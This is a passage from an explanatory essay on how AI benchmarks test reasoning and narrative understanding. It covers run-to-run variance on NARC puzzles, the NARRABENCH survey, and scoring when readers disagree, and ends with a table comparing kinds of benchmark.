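Each of these verdicts rests on a single attempt per condition. NARC reports that about one NARC verdict in six flipped across three runs of 34 puzzles. Chance can also make a story look necessary when it isn't. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle from the grids, with or without the story, and no chance from the story alone. It will fail without the story and succeed with it in $0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$ of runs. Chance can't plausibly explain a result that appears in all 11 models, so the painter puzzle is much stronger evidence than a puzzle with one success.

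Until late September, a length limit also cut off most of the reasoning models' attempts. The researchers are repeating those attempts without the limit. A model's count could gain puzzles that the model now solves with both the grids and the story, and would lose any that it now solves with the grids alone.

A reviewer approved every active puzzle, but no one has yet studied how people answer them. A study could test whether the answer key is as definite as the designers intend by checking whether people who read the painter's story agree on the missing grid.

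### Questions on which readers may differ

NARC requires one correct grid, and most story benchmarks also require one correct answer. *NARRABENCH* (Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper, 2025) found 78 benchmarks relevant to narrative understanding, 39 of them with open data. All but two of those it examined fixed the correct answers in advance.

To find out what was missing, they listed 50 tasks based on theories of narrative and estimated that existing benchmarks covered about 27% of them well. Nineteen benchmarks were about the content of the story, but only two were about narration, such as whose point of view a passage takes. Hamilton and colleagues found none for style and none ready to use for events. (Several datasets had labelled events, but nobody had turned them into benchmarks.)

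The 27% figure depends on the survey's list of tasks and on counting every task equally. The survey acknowledges that its list follows one tradition of narrative theory and that nobody has tested how important each task is for understanding a story. It also predates the benchmarks of 2026. It is better evidence of which subjects researchers have neglected than of how much they have neglected them.

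Hamilton and colleagues criticise the preference for single answers because readers can reasonably differ about a story's moral or how suspenseful it is. They distinguish questions with one answer, questions on which most readers agree, and questions on which answers vary with the reader. For the last kind, they favour scoring that accepts several answers.

A vote among readers can establish how many of them found the letter story suspenseful, because that question is about the readers, but it can't establish what Tom would have done. If 30 out of 100 found the story suspenseful, a model could be asked to estimate the percentage, and 30% would be exactly right. The result would apply to readers like those 100 and would need checking with other kinds of readers.

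### Which kind to use

A researcher who wants a model to write proofs or code should test it on proofs or code, because the test then resembles the job. Expert questions are better for testing specialist knowledge. Grid puzzles suit a researcher who wants to measure how well a model learns unfamiliar rules without language affecting the result.

Generated stories are best for finding out why a model makes a mistake about beliefs. A program can have a character stay in the room, or add 30 irrelevant events, and still give the right answer for each version. New mysteries are better for testing whether a model can combine scattered clues, though they take more work to write and are harder to vary. A text game is better than either for exact answers about what would have happened, because a researcher can run it again.

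Open what-if questions are worth using despite their uncertain answers when people will rely on the model to explain possible consequences, such as those of a new policy. A test can show whether the model's explanations skip steps or ignore the premise, but people who know the subject still have to judge whether the steps are true.

The table below compares the main kinds of benchmark. The claims in the last column apply to items like those tested. Extending them to other tasks requires the same kind of further evidence that the letter story did.

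| Kind of test | Exactness | Cost of new items | Resistance to contamination | Room left for improvement | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proofs | Exact, if the formal statement is right | High for a worthwhile new theorem | High for unproved theorems, low for published ones | Plenty, since there are always harder theorems | The model can prove theorems like these. |
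| Software tests | Exact for the inputs tested | Moderate, and higher for long tasks | Low once tasks and solutions are public | Plenty on tasks that take people days | Its code works on the tested inputs. |
| Expert questions | As good as the experts' knowledge | High | Low once published | Some: 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam | It can answer specialist questions. |
| Grid puzzles | Exact | Moderate, including trials with people | High while hidden | Little: 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 | It can learn the rules of small, closed worlds. |
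| Generated stories | Exact under the program's rules | Very low once the program exists | High for each story, low for the format | Unclear for models newer than GPT-5.4 on StorySim | It can track events and beliefs under those rules. |
| New mysteries | Good for the culprit, weaker for which clues matter | High | High until published | Little on *Watson & Holmes*, where GPT-5 scored 2.10 and the practical maximum is about 2.45 | It can combine clues to reach the author's solution. |
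| Open what-if questions | Depends on the judge and the requirements | Moderate | Moderate: the questions are public, but there is no single answer to memorise | Unclear: the best score is 64.62%, with no human score for comparison | It can write explicit explanations that cover the expected points. |
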